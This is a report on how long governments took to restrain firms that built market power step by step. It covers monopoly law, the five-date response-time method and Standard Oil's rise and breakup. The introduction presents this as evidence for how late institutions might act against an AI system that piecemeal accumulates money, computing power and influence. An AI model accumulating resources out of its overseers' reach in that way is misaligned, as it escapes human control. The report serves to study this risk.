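# How long societies took to respond to companies that built market power step by step, and what this suggests about an AI that accumulates resources

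## Market power, monopoly law and how to time a response

Some companies have come to control most of an industry through many steps that each looked much like ordinary business, such as buying a rival, winning a discount from a supplier or signing customers to an exclusive contract. This pattern is called gradual accumulation, meaning growth in power through many steps, none of which alone provokes a decisive response. The long history of US monopoly law offers evidence on how long a society takes to notice and then restrain power that grows this way. Congress passed the Sherman Act, the country's main law against monopoly, in 1890, and governments have used it against very large firms, on and off, ever since.

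People who study the risks of advanced AI are interested in this record because an AI system might gather money, computing power and influence in the same piecemeal way. If institutions needed decades to restrain companies, they might act too late to restrain such a system.

### Market power, and why market share is a rough guide to it

Market power is the ability of a firm to hold prices, terms or quality away from competitive levels without losing most of its business. Suppose a firm makes paint. Each tin costs $8 in materials and labour, and the plant costs $2,000 a month, which includes a normal return for investors. At $10 a tin, the firm sells 1,000 tins a month and breaks even. It then raises the price to $12. If rivals sell similar paint nearby, it might lose 900 of those sales. The remaining 100 tins bring in $400 after materials and labour, so the firm loses $1,600 a month once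 it has paid for the plant. If no rival is close, it might keep 800 sales, bring in $3,200 after materials and labour, and clear $1,200 a month. The firm has market power only in the second case. The customers who stay then pay $1,600 a month more in total, and 200 tins that people would have bought at $10 go unsold.

Almost every business has some market power. *Competition And Monopoly*, a 2008 U.S. Department of Justice report that the department withdrew the next year but is still a useful digest of the case law, gives the example of a dry cleaner who can charge slightly more because some customers would rather not walk another block. Nobody thinks the government should sue over that, so American courts look for monopoly power, which the Supreme Court has defined as the power to control prices or exclude competition. In practice, this means market power that is substantial and durable.

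Market power is hard to measure directly. Economists have a simple index, the price minus the cost of producing one more unit, divided by the price. For the paint firm, the index is a third when the price is $12. But it is already a fifth at $10, when the firm earns only a normal return, because any business with a costly plant has to charge more than its running costs to survive. Accounting profits are misleading too, because accountants do not measure depreciation or risk as an economist would, and a high return may only reflect a gamble that paid off. So courts usually begin with the firm's market share and then look at how easily others could enter.

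Market share is a proxy for market power, and sometimes a bad one. A firm might sell 800 of the 1,000 tins in a market while many small producers sell the other 200. If the small producers have idle machines and can triple their output as soon as the price rises, they can supply 600 tins, so the large firm has little control over the price despite its 80 percent share. A firm with a 45 percent share could have far more control if its rivals are already producing at full capacity. Technology can also change so fast that a high share lasts only until the next product arrives.

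A company's market share also depends on how the market is defined. In a 1956 case, the chemical company du Pont made over 70 percent of American cellophane, but cellophane made up less than 20 percent of all flexible packaging. The Supreme Court chose the wider market, and du Pont won. Critics have objected ever since that the Court looked at the substitutes buyers turned to after du Pont had already raised its price. Any monopolist will raise its price until customers start to consider alternatives, so some substitute will always look close at a monopoly price.

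### What monopolization requires

Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids firms to "monopolize". *Enforcement of Section 2 of the Sherman Act* (Adkinson, Grimm and Bryan, 2008), a Federal Trade Commission staff paper, sets out the test that the Supreme Court gave in 1966. A plaintiff must prove that the firm has monopoly power in a relevant market and that it wilfully gained or kept that power by some means other than a better product, business skill or historical accident. Section 2 also forbids attempts to monopolize, for which the plaintiff must prove anticompetitive conduct, a specific intent to monopolize and a dangerous probability of success.

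Judges have never fixed the market share that proves the first element, monopoly power. The usual starting point is Judge Learned Hand's remark in the 1945 case against the aluminium maker Alcoa that 90 percent of a market is enough for a monopoly, 60 or 64 percent is doubtful, and 33 percent is certainly not enough. In 2008 the U.S. Department of Justice knew of no court that had found monopoly power in a firm with less than half the market. It proposed presuming monopoly power, unless the firm could rebut this, where a firm had held more than two thirds of the market for a significant period and looked likely to keep that share.

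Size alone is lawful because of the second element. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tells businesses that it is not illegal to have a monopoly, to charge high prices, or to pursue a monopoly with methods that others find aggressive, so long as the methods are not unreasonable. When the U.S. Supreme Court cleared the United States Steel Corporation in 1920, it wrote that "the law does not make mere size an offence". One reason for this rule is that the hope of monopoly profit is part of what drives firms to invent and invest, and a law that punished winners would discourage firms from competing. The other reason is that shutting out a rival and outcompeting one often look the same from outside, and a court that confuses the two may end up protecting high prices.

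Monopoly law can make it hard to stop a gradual accumulation early. Adkinson and colleagues note that conduct that is illegal for a monopolist may be legal for a firm that is still gaining market power, because the same contract may do no harm until the firm is powerful. A practice can therefore become illegal even though the firm hasn't changed it. No one announces when this happens, and a court may settle the date only many years later.

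Not everyone accepts that the law had to develop this way. *What You Need to Know About Section 2 of the Sherman Act* (2020), from the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, blames a movement of conservative scholars who reoriented antitrust around low consumer prices from the 1970s. It says they overturned a mid-century consensus that merely holding monopoly power was illegal. That probably overstates the earlier position. Adkinson and colleagues describe leading commentators after the war who urged such a "no fault" rule, and a Justice Department that brought many cases but did not adopt it. Both papers say that federal enforcement became more cautious from about the 1980s, which matters when comparing slow responses from different eras.

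### How European law differs

Article 102 of the European Union's founding treaty forbids the "abuse of a dominant position", but it too allows a firm to become dominant on its merits. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) define dominance as economic strength that lets a firm behave, to an appreciable extent, independently of its competitors, its customers and ultimately consumers. Under the guidelines, a firm is either dominant or not, while market power is a matter of degree.

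The European threshold is lower. A market share of 50 percent or more, held over a sustained period, is itself evidence of dominance except in exceptional circumstances. Dominance is unlikely below 40 percent, though the Commission allows for cases where rivals cannot expand or customers depend on the firm. A dominant firm has a "special responsibility" not to distort competition, but it can defend its conduct by showing an objective justification. Article 102 covers exploitation as well as exclusion, so charging excessive prices can itself be an abuse, whereas an American monopolist may charge what it likes. The American statute reaches further in one respect, because it covers attempts to monopolize by firms that are not yet monopolists, while Article 102 applies only to firms that are already dominant. A company with a steady 55 percent of a market could therefore be open to a European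 case for years before an American plaintiff had much chance of winning one.

### Who can act and what they can order

Legislatures write the rules, and can also impose duties on large firms without waiting for anyone to prove an offence. In the United States, many parties can enforce antitrust law. Only the Justice Department can bring Sherman Act claims for the federal government, but the FTC pursues the same conduct under a separate statute against unfair methods of competition. State attorneys general can sue for their states and residents. Private parties, including competitors and customers, can sue for three times the damage they suffered. So one inattentive agency cannot block a response by itself, although a private plaintiff rarely has the means to break up a national company.

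Courts decide antitrust cases in stages. The defendant asks the judge to dismiss the complaint. If that fails, the sides exchange documents and question witnesses, and then the defendant can ask for judgment without a trial. Trial, remedy and appeals follow. The American Economic Liberties Project says that the sides usually argue hardest over how to define the market, and that most cases end in settlement or dismissal before trial.

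A structural remedy changes what a firm owns, for example through a breakup or a forced sale (a divestiture), while a behavioural remedy leaves the firm whole and regulates its conduct. The mildest behavioural orders forbid only the acts that broke the law. Broader ones also forbid similar acts that could have the same result, and some require the firm to do something, such as connect a rival to a network or license a patent. A judge can impose either kind of remedy after trial, or the parties can agree to it in a consent decree, a settlement that a court enters as a binding order, usually without a finding of guilt.

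Breakups and behavioural orders both have drawbacks. A breakup is simplest when a firm grew by buying others, because the boundaries between the businesses are still visible. A firm that grew from within may have no obvious place to split it. Behavioural orders are easier to adjust, but critics cited by the U.S. Department of Justice call them weak against market power that has already built up, and warn that they may ban tactics the firm no longer needs. The department also stressed that a remedy should reopen the opportunity for competition but need not lead to any particular market share. A remedy can therefore succeed legally and still leave a firm as dominant as before if the firm won its monopoly fairly and broke the law only in defending it.

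### Five dates and three delays

The method compares cases a century apart by using the same five dates from each: when the firm became dominant, when public alarm became widespread, when the first official inquiry began, when a plaintiff filed the suit that led to the main remedy (the decisive suit), and when that remedy took effect. The notice delay runs from dominance to alarm, the action delay from alarm to the decisive suit, and the court delay from the suit to the remedy. The response time is the sum of these three delays.

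Northgate is an invented salt refiner. It buys small refineries through the 1950s, and its share of national sales passes two thirds in 1960. In 1967 a jump in food prices puts it on front pages across the country, and in 1969 a federal agency opens an inquiry. One state sues in 1971, but a judge dismisses the case in 1973. The Justice Department files its own suit in 1974 and wins at trial in 1979. Appeals run until 1981, and Northgate sells half its refineries in 1982.

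| Event | Year | Delay ending at this date |
|---|---|---|
| Northgate passes two thirds of the market | 1960 | |
| Public alarm becomes widespread | 1967 | Notice: 7 years |
| First official inquiry opens | 1969 | |
| Justice Department files the decisive suit | 1974 | Action: 7 years |
| Sale of refineries takes effect | 1982 | Court: 8 years |

The response time is 22 years. The inquiry does not mark the start or end of a separate delay, but it divides the action delay into two parts. Officials took two years to begin looking, and the successful suit came five years after that.

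If the newspapers had turned against Northgate in 1955, before it was dominant, the notice delay would be minus 5 years and the action delay 19, but the total would still be 22 because it depends only on the first and last dates. An error about when alarm began moves years from one delay to another, which matters a good deal when deciding who was slow.

### Judgement calls

The date a firm became dominant needs a convention more than the other dates do. This report uses the year in which the firm's share passed about two thirds, close to the level at which the U.S. Department of Justice would have presumed monopoly power. Where sources disagree, the date becomes a range. If Northgate crossed the line between 1957 and 1962, its notice delay was 5 to 10 years and its response time 20 to 25. Using the European figure of 50 percent would make the date of dominance earlier and every response look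 slower. For products that are free to users, a count of users or searches may have to replace sales, as the European Commission accepts. Even the lawyers who bring these cases can struggle to name a date. When a judge in the Google search case asked at a 2023 hearing when the violation began, the plaintiffs' side answered that it began once Google's share and power had passed a certain point.

The method also relies on hindsight. It counts a market share of two thirds as the start of dominance partly because we now know the share lasted. People at the time could not be sure it would, so some of what the method records as notice delay was reasonable waiting.

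The date of public alarm is the least precise of the five. A complaint from an injured rival is not enough to establish it, since rivals tend to complain about successful firms. Establishing it takes broader evidence, such as sustained press coverage, legislative hearings or organised campaigns.

A failed attempt does not end the action delay. The state's suit against Northgate falls inside that delay because the company was as powerful after the dismissal as before. Starting the court delay in 1971 instead would give an action delay of 4 years and a court delay of 11, again with the same total. But the rule hides the time that courts spent on the losing case, so a fair account of any company has to list failed suits against it and weak early settlements next to the main dates.

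The last date to record is that of the remedy, not the verdict, because a finding of guilt does not by itself restrain anyone, and the market may change before a remedy is in place. The California Lawyers Association makes this point about the Google litigation, in which a case about search had become a case about AI by the time the judge had to choose a remedy. When a case settles, the last date is the day the consent decree takes effect. Settlement tends to shorten the court delay but sometimes brings weaker terms, so a quick ending does not prove that the outcome was good.

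When a company wins its case, there is no remedy to mark the end of the response time. The comparison still includes such cases, marked as having no remedy, because dropping them would leave only the firms that lost. They are also hard to interpret. Investors formed United States Steel in 1901, the government sued in 1911, and the company won in 1920. That could be nineteen years of failure to restrain a giant company, or it could be the right outcome, since the U.S. Supreme Court thought the evidence showed that the company did not control steel prices. But the justices also considered the ten years that had passed before the government sued. They wrote that the delay did not bar the suit, but they counted the money that the company had spent and the public had invested in the meantime as a reason not to break the company up.

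## Standard Oil, 1870–1911

In 1870 John D. Rockefeller and his partners incorporated the Standard Oil Company in Cleveland, Ohio, to refine crude oil into kerosene for lamps. Refineries cost little to build at the time, and well over a hundred firms ran one. Federal investigators later put Standard's share of national refining capacity in 1870 at 10 percent (Orbach and Campbell Rebling, 2012, *The Antitrust Curse of Bigness*). *The Problem of Bigness* (Lamoreaux, 2019) gives a lower figure for the start of the decade, about 4 percent of the petroleum industry. By 1880 Standard had at least 90 percent.

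### From one refiner among many to nine tenths of the industry

Refiners had tried to hold prices up by agreement, but they kept undercutting each other, and Rockefeller dismissed such pacts as "ropes of sand". The railroads that carried the oil had the same trouble. In late 1871 they drew up a plan with a few large refiners, Rockefeller among them, under the name of the South Improvement Company. The railroads would divide the oil traffic in fixed shares, and the refiners would route their shipments to keep each railroad at its share. In return, these refiners would get a rebate (a discount on their own freight) and a drawback (a payment on every barrel that an outsider shipped).

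Crane (2012), in *Were Standard Oil's Railroad Rebates and Drawbacks Cost Justified?*, illustrates the terms with a list price of $2.00 a barrel, a rebate of 50 cents and a drawback of 50 cents. Suppose a member and an outsider each ship 1,000 barrels. The outsider pays $2,000. The member pays $1,500 and receives $500 of the outsider's payment, so its freight costs $1,000. The outsider would have to refine oil for a dollar a barrel less than the member to match its combined cost of refining and freight.

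When news of the plan reached western Pennsylvania's oil producers, they stopped selling crude to the refiners involved. The historian Charles Morris, quoted on the free-market blog MasterResource, writes that Standard was effectively out of business by early March 1872 and that up to 5,000 refinery workers in Cleveland lost their jobs. The plan collapsed before the railroads put it into effect, and the producers called off their embargo in early April.

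But the other Cleveland refiners had expected for several months to face those freight rates, and Rockefeller used that time to buy them out. In 1871 and 1872 Standard acquired all but three or four of the city's 35 to 40 refineries. Its lawyers later pointed out that some of these purchases began before the parties signed the South Improvement contract on January 18, 1872. Crane answers that they had settled the terms by late 1871, that rumours were already going round, and that Rockefeller himself cited the rebates and drawbacks when he urged rivals to sell.

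The most influential account of this episode is Granitz and Klein's *Monopolization by "Raising Rivals' Costs"* (1996). In Lamoreaux's summary, they argue that firms outside a price-fixing ring usually do well because they can undersell its members. The Cleveland refiners instead sold out at prices they thought too low, which makes sense only if they expected their costs to be much higher than Standard's.

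Standard then secretly merged with refiners in other cities who had also joined the plan. It now shipped so much oil that it could demand new rebates from the railroads, and these rebates helped it buy most of the remaining independents. According to *The American Petroleum Industry* (Williamson, Andreano and Menezes, 1966), Standard's control peaked in 1878, when it also had a near monopoly of the pipelines that gathered crude from the wells. It kept buying businesses long after that. Government lawyers eventually counted 223 acquired businesses, including 123 refineries. Standard bought about half of the 223 after 1879, and it dismantled at least 75 of the refineries.

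### Why each step was hard to see or to oppose

Railroads gave discounts to many large shippers, and almost nobody paid the list price. Crane notes that the common law generally forbade railroads to discriminate between customers but did not forbid a customer to accept the better rate. Congress did not make it an offence to accept such a discount until 1903. The deals were also secret. A refiner in Pittsburgh could suspect that a competitor was paying less but could not prove it, and the railroad had good reason to keep quiet, since its other customers would have wanted the same terms.

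The purchases looked voluntary. No law controlled mergers, and most sellers took shares in Standard and went on running their old plants. A former competitor who now held Standard stock was unlikely to complain to a legislature. People who dealt with his firm might see the same manager in the same building and not know that the firm had a new owner.

Consumers had little to complain about either. Refined oil fell from about 25 cents a gallon to less than 10 cents during the 1870s, much faster than prices in general. This does not show that the market was competitive, because a monopolist will also expand output when demand is growing and may cut its price when costs are falling, as Scherer (2005) points out in *Technological Innovation and Monopolization*. Federal investigators found that the gap between crude and refined prices had shrunk most between 1866 and 1872, before Standard could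 have influenced it. But a family buying lamp oil in 1878 could see only that it was cheap, not what it would have cost with a hundred refiners still competing.

### Alarm without a remedy, 1872–1890

Those who sold oil to Standard or competed with it saw the danger first. They campaigned against the South Improvement Company in 1872, and a committee of Congress quickly took evidence on the company and Pennsylvania's legislature repealed its charter. The campaign defeated the company's plan before it operated, but the plan had already helped Standard buy refineries in Cleveland, and nobody reversed those purchases.

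In 1879 a New York legislative committee investigating the railroads heard extensive evidence about Standard's special rates. Producers challenged the railroad contracts in the Pennsylvania courts, then settled privately with Standard and the Pennsylvania Railroad. In 1881 the journalist Henry Demarest Lloyd brought the dispute to a national readership with "Story of a Great Monopoly" in the *Atlantic Monthly*.

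By then Standard consisted of about forty companies, but Ohio did not allow a corporation to hold stock in other corporations. In January 1882 its lawyer, Samuel Dodd, got around this with a trust. Stockholders gave nine trustees all the shares of 14 companies and a majority of the shares of 26 more, and received certificates in exchange. Because the trustees voted the shares, they could run the forty companies as one although no company owned another. Rockefeller held certificates for 41 percent of the value.

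Producers of whisky, sugar, lead and cottonseed oil soon formed their own combinations, and "trust" became the popular word for any business that seemed to be taking over an industry. These new combinations turned a dispute about oil into a national issue. Orbach and Campbell Rebling quote the historian William Letwin, who wrote that few people between 1888 and 1890 doubted that the public hated the trusts.

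In 1887, fifteen years after Standard had taken over oil refining in Cleveland, Congress outlawed railroad rebates in the Interstate Commerce Act. Federal investigators reported that the company kept receiving what amounted to rebates until Congress closed a loophole in 1906. More than a dozen states passed antitrust laws before Congress did.

President Benjamin Harrison signed the Sherman Act in July 1890. William Howard Taft, a later president, called Standard one of the chief reasons for passing it. Early drafts dealt only with combinations of firms, until the Senate Judiciary Committee added the ban on monopolization in Section 2. By then, Standard had dominated oil refining for more than a decade, and federal lawyers took another sixteen years to file the suit that broke it up.

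### Ohio wins and the company moves to New Jersey

Ohio acted before the federal government did. In May 1890 David K. Watson, the state's attorney general, asked the Ohio Supreme Court to dissolve the Standard Oil Company of Ohio. He argued that the company had broken its charter by handing control to the trustees. The company answered that its stockholders, not the company itself, had signed the trust agreement.

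Watson was a Republican, and Marcus Hanna, the party's leading figure in Ohio, wrote to warn him about his career. Hanna said he had regarded Watson as "in the line of political promotion" and that bringing such a case was a great mistake. A later attorney general said Watson had also received repeated offers of bribes to drop it. Lamoreaux considers the bribery charge hard to substantiate, but Hanna's letters survive. Standard later gave $250,000 to Hanna's fund to defeat the Democratic candidate in the 1896 presidential election.

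Watson carried on and won on March 2, 1892, when the court ruled that the company was in effect a party to an agreement meant to crush competition. The ruling came less than two years after he filed the suit, which was fast by the standards of later monopoly cases. But the judges only ordered the company to leave the trust and did not revoke its charter.

Three weeks later the trustees met to dissolve the trust, but the same people kept running the business. New Jersey had recently changed its law to let corporations own stock in other corporations. Standard moved its legal home there and reorganised as a holding company, a company whose business is to own others. Ohio's judges could do little about a company chartered in New Jersey. As other trusts reorganised in the same way, the states brought fewer suits of this kind.

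Watson's victory shows that a finding of guilt may achieve little when the remedy targets a company's legal form. Standard's power came from its refineries, pipelines and railroad contracts, and the order left it with all of them.

### The federal case

Federal judges at first struggled to apply the Sherman Act to a single large corporation. States chartered corporations, and judges feared that a broad reading of federal power would strip the states of their authority over them. In 1895 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a federal suit against the sugar trust, and it did not use the act to block a large holding company until 1904.

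Public attention returned in the same years. Ida Tarbell's articles on Standard in *McClure's* magazine became a two-volume book in 1904. She had a personal stake in the story. Tarbell believed that Rockefeller's tank cars had ruined her father, who made wooden oil barrels. Her brother was treasurer of Pure Oil, a competitor, and supplied her with information. The Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil* emphasizes these connections and argues that rivals' grievances drove the prosecution more than consumers' interests did. Tarbell's motives explain why she investigated so hard, but they do not settle whether she was right, and much of her evidence came from sworn testimony.

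In May 1906 the Bureau of Corporations, a federal investigative agency, reported that Standard had used railroads and unfair practices to control the industry. President Theodore Roosevelt released the findings a day after he received them. The Justice Department sued later that year. In 1907 the Bureau published a fuller report that traced the monopoly mainly to control of transport. According to *Standard Oil*, a slide presentation from hearings held by US agencies, the government alleged a single conspiracy that began in 1870 and had three periods, divided at 1882 and 1899.

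Proving this required reviewing almost forty years of business. The printed record and briefs ran to more than 13,500 pages, and the Supreme Court complained of "a jungle of conflicting testimony". A lower federal court ruled against the company in 1909. On May 15, 1911, the Supreme Court agreed and gave Standard six months to separate into 34 companies. Chief Justice Edward White held that the size of the combination raised a presumption that its owners meant to monopolize, and that their treatment of competitors made this certain. He did not try to measure the harm to consumers.

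### A shrinking share before the breakup

Standard was already losing market share by then. The figures below for 1870 and 1904 come from the Bureau of Corporations, and the rest come from Williamson and colleagues.

| Year | Standard's share of US refining |
|---|---|
| 1870 | 10% |
| 1880 | 90–95% |
| 1884 | About 75% |
| 1899 | 82% |
| 1904 | Over 84% |
| 1906 | 70% |
| 1911 | 64% |

The Bureau's 1904 figure measures the oil that Standard and its affiliates processed, while the others measure refining capacity. This probably explains some of the apparent drop in the next two years, but Standard's share clearly fell over the longer term. By 1911 it was 64 percent, slightly below the two-thirds line that this report uses to date dominance. Judge Learned Hand later called a 64 percent share doubtful evidence of a monopoly.

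Standard Oil lost market share before its breakup mainly because of new oil fields. Around 1880, it could not lay pipelines quickly enough to take all the crude from the Bradford field in Pennsylvania, and independent refiners grew by using the rest. After 1900, drillers found huge deposits on the Gulf Coast, in the middle of the country and in California. Standard's strength was in kerosene, and Gulf Coast crude yielded little of it. Gulf Oil and the Texas Company built large businesses there, partly by selling fuel oil. Standard's share of fuel oil sales dropped from about 85 percent in 1899 to 31 percent in the years before the breakup, though it still sold about three quarters of the kerosene.

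State enforcement may have helped too. Texas had brought an antitrust action against Standard's main marketing affiliate there, and Williamson and colleagues list the state's legal climate among the usual explanations for Standard's decision to stay out of the Gulf fields. Although no state had managed to break Standard up, Texas may have kept it out of the region where its strongest competitors appeared.

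### The dispute over how Standard won

For decades many people believed that Standard had ruined its rivals by predatory pricing, selling below cost until competitors gave up and then raising prices. Government lawyers alleged that it had done this in more than a hundred local markets. McGee (1958), in *Predatory Price Cutting*, reexamined the trial record and rejected this belief.

McGee argued that a dominant firm loses more from predatory pricing than its rivals do. If a firm with three quarters of a market sells 750 barrels and its rivals together sell 250, forcing the price a dollar a barrel below everyone's cost loses the firm $750 and its rivals $250. The rivals can also shut down until the price recovers, and someone else can buy a refinery that goes bankrupt. Buying competitors out with a share of the future monopoly profit is cheaper. McGee added that a firm needs market power before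 it can pay for predatory pricing, so predatory pricing cannot explain how it got that power.

McGee then checked the testimony on every refinery Standard was known to have bought, and found no case in which price cutting had forced a refiner to sell. He found fewer than ten local dealers who might have sold or disappeared because of price cutting. Some of the accusations had other explanations. A former employee blamed Standard's delivery wagons for wiping out Cleveland's kerosene peddlers, whose number fell from 115 in 1902 to 40 in 1908. A Standard witness pointed out that the number of natural-gas meters in the city rose from zero to almost 84,000 in the same years.

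Leslie (2012), in *Revisiting the Revisionist History of Standard Oil*, objects that McGee never compared Standard's prices with its costs, which is the only way to show that it did not sell below cost. Leslie also thinks McGee dismissed hostile witnesses too easily. One former employee in Augusta, Georgia, testified that Standard cut prices to drive out competitors. McGee discounted this partly because the man said Standard did so only as a last resort, but selling below cost as a last resort still counts. Leslie is right that McGee claimed too much when he suggested Standard may never have used the tactic. But the disputed incidents mostly concern local sales after Standard was dominant, and Leslie's objections do not affect McGee's point about the 1870s. McGee himself said his findings were no "verdict of acquittal", since Standard had still built a monopoly by merger.

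Granitz and Klein offer a better explanation of the early years. In their account, Standard helped the railroads run a cartel by shifting its shipments among them so that none gained by cutting its rates. In return, the railroads gave Standard lower rates than its competitors could get. Klein (2012), in *The "Hub-and-Spoke" Conspiracy that Created the Standard Oil Monopoly*, says that scholars now almost universally accept that these rates were crucial. But Klein is defending his own theory. Priest (2012) disputes it in *Rethinking the Economic Basis of the Standard Oil Refining Monopoly* and thinks the company's success is still poorly understood.

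Standard's defenders reply that it earned its discounts. Executives of one railroad said that sixty carloads of oil a day would let them run solid oil trains, shorten the round trip from Cleveland to New York from thirty days to ten, and cut the investment in freight cars from $900,000 to $300,000. Crane accepts that such savings were real and justified part of the rebates. But at first Standard could not fill sixty cars alone and had to pool its oil with that of other Cleveland refiners. Nobody has shown that the discounts matched the savings, and Standard's own lawyers made little attempt to show it.

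The drawbacks are harder to defend. Standard said that one of them, from the New York Central, was payment for storing other refiners' oil. But part of the payment was a percentage of the freight charge, which didn't depend on how long the oil was stored. The percentage was also based on the rate listed for Standard, so the railroad owed Standard the same amount even if it secretly gave an independent refiner a discount.

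The business historian Alfred Chandler gave more weight to the refineries themselves. According to his comparison, which Scherer reports, independent plants spent about 1.5 cents to refine a gallon in 1885, while Standard's much larger plants spent less than half a cent. Scherer doubts that size alone could produce so wide a gap, and the Bureau of Corporations found little difference in cost between Standard and its larger rivals in the 1900s. Lamoreaux also points out that most of the improvements Chandler describes came after the 1870s, when Standard was already dominant. Efficiency therefore explains the company's lasting success better than its rise. Even Tarbell conceded, in a chapter of her book titled *The Legitimate Greatness of the Standard Oil Company*, that special privileges alone could not account for its success.

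### What the delay cost

Scherer used patent counts to examine whether Standard's monopoly slowed innovation. The number of American patents on oil refining grew fastest before 1870, stopped growing and stayed below its late-1860s level while Standard was dominant, and rose again after the breakup. Of 363 refining patents from 1880 to 1900, Scherer could trace only 34 to Standard's main companies, and one chemist, Hermann Frasch, was responsible for more than half of those. The figure of 34 may be too low, because the search left out many small affiliates and some employees may have kept patents in their own names. New industries also tend to produce a burst of inventions early on, which could explain the fast growth before 1870, and cars would have encouraged research after 1911 whoever owned the refineries. The patent counts are therefore consistent with a monopoly that slowed innovation,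 but they cannot prove it.

Gasoline gives a more direct example. Around 1909 William Burton, who ran production at Standard's Indiana company, found a way to get far more gasoline from each barrel of crude by using heat to break up its heavier parts, a process called thermal cracking. He asked headquarters in New York for $1 million to develop it, but headquarters refused because it thought the process too dangerous. The Indiana company went ahead after Standard's breakup made it independent, and refiners produced 91 million barrels of gasoline by Burton's method between 1913 and 1920. The refusal delayed the process by a few years at most, but the number of cars was growing quickly during that time.

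Consumers may also have lost something. The gap between crude and refined prices stayed flat after the 1870s. If Standard's costs kept falling, as Chandler believed, the company probably kept much of the saving.

It is less clear that the breakup helped buyers. The same people owned all 34 companies at first, which gave them little reason to compete hard. The price of gasoline almost doubled between October 1911 and January 1913, though demand from motorists was also rising. Rockefeller's fortune grew from about $300 million at the time of the ruling to more than $900 million by the end of 1913. The Cato Institute takes this as a sign that the remedy failed and that new competitors were already weakening Standard Oil's hold on the market. Burton's process is the best evidence that the breakup did help, because a manager in Indiana no longer needed permission from New York to adopt it.

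### The five dates

No one recorded the year in which Standard's share of American refining passed two thirds. If the share had risen steadily from 10 percent in 1870 to 90 percent in 1878, it would have passed that mark late in 1875. But Standard bought its rivals in bursts, so this report uses a range of 1875 to 1878. It dates public alarm to 1881, when Lloyd's article spread the complaint beyond the oil trade.

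| Event | Year | Delay ending at this date |
|---|---|---|
| Congress opens the first inquiry, into the South Improvement Company | 1872 | |
| Standard passes two thirds of US refining | 1875–1878 | |
| Public alarm becomes widespread | 1881 | Notice: 3 to 6 years |
| Justice Department files the decisive suit | 1906 | Action: 25 years |
| Standard separates into 34 companies | 1911 | Court: 5 years |

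The response time is 33 to 36 years. If public alarm began with the protests of 1872, the notice delay is minus 3 to minus 6 years and the action delay is 34 years. If it began in 1888, when hostility to trusts in general was clear, the notice delay is 10 to 13 years and the action delay is 18 years.

If the action delay is counted from 1881, there was no federal antitrust law to use against Standard for the first nine years. The Sherman Act was in force for the remaining sixteen, and Ohio won its case near the start of that period, in 1892.

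## The merger wave and laws meant to stop monopoly early, 1895–1976

The first Sherman Act case to reach the Supreme Court, *United States v. E. C. Knight Company* (1895), was about sugar. By early 1892 the American Sugar Refining Company produced about 65 percent of the nation's refined sugar. It controlled every refinery in the country except four in Philadelphia, which produced 33 percent, and one in Boston, which produced 2 percent. In March it bought the four Philadelphia refineries with its own shares, bringing its total to 98 percent. According to the facts set out in the Court's opinion, it signed separate contracts with the owners of each refinery, and each group of owners acted without knowing what the others were doing.

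The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the company in January 1895. It assumed that the company had a monopoly but held that refining sugar was manufacturing, not interstate commerce, so the Sherman Act did not apply. The Court said it need not discuss whether a series of separate purchase contracts, which it called "tentacles," could count as one combination.

Two years later the Court outlawed a price-fixing agreement among railroads. Kovacic (1989) writes in *Failed Expectations* that businessmen and their lawyers concluded from the two rulings that the law would punish rivals who fixed prices together but tolerate rivals who merged. They may have misread the Court, since the price-fixing decisions could also have supported suits against mergers. But Attorney General Richard Olney did not want to bring such suits. Soon after losing the sugar case, he wrote that he had taken responsibility for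 not prosecuting "under a law I believe to be no good".

### How 1,800 firms became 160

Between 1896 and 1904, about 1,800 firms disappeared into nearly 160 combinations of direct competitors, by Lamoreaux's count. At a conservative estimate, a third of the combinations started with more than 70 percent of their markets, and half had more than 40 percent. So roughly fifty industries acquired a dominant firm in about eight years. Kovacic cites a broader count, in which about 3,000 manufacturing and mining firms disappeared. Besides the rulings, New Jersey's holding-company law contributed by making such mergers much easier to arrange.

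Many of the newly merged companies soon lost their market power. Unless they could keep newcomers out, they lost market share whenever they raised prices. Lamoreaux reports a study of 136 large mergers that found 37 percent had failed completely by 1932 and only 44 percent had succeeded. In many industries, then, a slow government response did little lasting harm. But the firms that survived were much harder to dislodge. Of the 100 largest companies in 1919, more than 90 percent had at least as much in assets half a century later, adjusted for inflation.

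### A fast response to a conspicuous merger

The Great Northern and the Northern Pacific ran competing railroads from the Great Lakes to the Pacific. In 1896 the Supreme Court blocked a plan to put the Northern Pacific under the Great Northern's control because the plan broke Minnesota law. Early in 1901 the two railroads jointly bought about 98 percent of the stock of a third, the Burlington, which had about 8,000 miles of line. That November the two railroads' leading shareholders, including James J. Hill and J. Pierpont Morgan, tried again to unite them, this time by placing both under a New Jersey holding company.

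The government sued in March 1902 and won in the U.S. Supreme Court by five votes to four in March 1904. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote in *Northern Securities Company v. United States* (1904) that the "mere existence" of the combination was a menace to free commerce. The government had to prove only that the combination tended to create a monopoly, not that it had created a complete one.

The ruling came 28 months after the holding company was formed. Standard Oil had avoided a federal breakup suit for decades, but it had grown through scores of purchases, many of them secret. The railroad merger joined two well-known competitors in a single public step, so officials did not have to connect a series of separate deals.

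Kovacic credits the ruling, along with the stock market crash of 1903, with ending the merger wave. But nearly the whole wave had taken place by then, during the nine years when businesses believed the law allowed them to form monopolies by merging. The Justice Department then spent more than a decade trying to break up companies that had already formed, including Standard Oil.

### Good trusts and bad trusts

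President Theodore Roosevelt wanted to attack only the trusts that did harm. Congress refused to let him decide which ones did, but in 1903 it created the Bureau of Corporations to publicise abuses.

Meatpacking showed how hard it was to tell a company with a better method from one abusing its market power. Gustavus Swift made fresh beef cheaper in eastern cities by slaughtering cattle in the Midwest and shipping the meat in refrigerated railroad cars. By 1887 Swift and three other firms supplied about 85 percent of the interstate market. Butchers and ranchers complained, as people usually do when they lose business to a better method. But the packers were also fixing prices, and after a court injunction stopped them in 1902, the three largest set up a jointly owned company that adjusted its output to keep prices steady.

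The Bureau's 1905 report largely cleared the packers. As Lamoreaux recounts, it found their prices reasonable and their profits modest, and it did not pursue the jointly owned company. The report also damaged the government's case, because a judge would not let prosecutors use the data the Bureau had collected. A jury acquitted the packers in a second case in 1912. They dissolved the joint company anyway and began buying stockyards and wholesale businesses, which made them more efficient but also gave them more ways to squeeze competitors. It took the government until 1920, 18 years after the first injunction, to get them to agree to sell the stockyards. Economists still cannot say how much of the packers' power came from efficiency.

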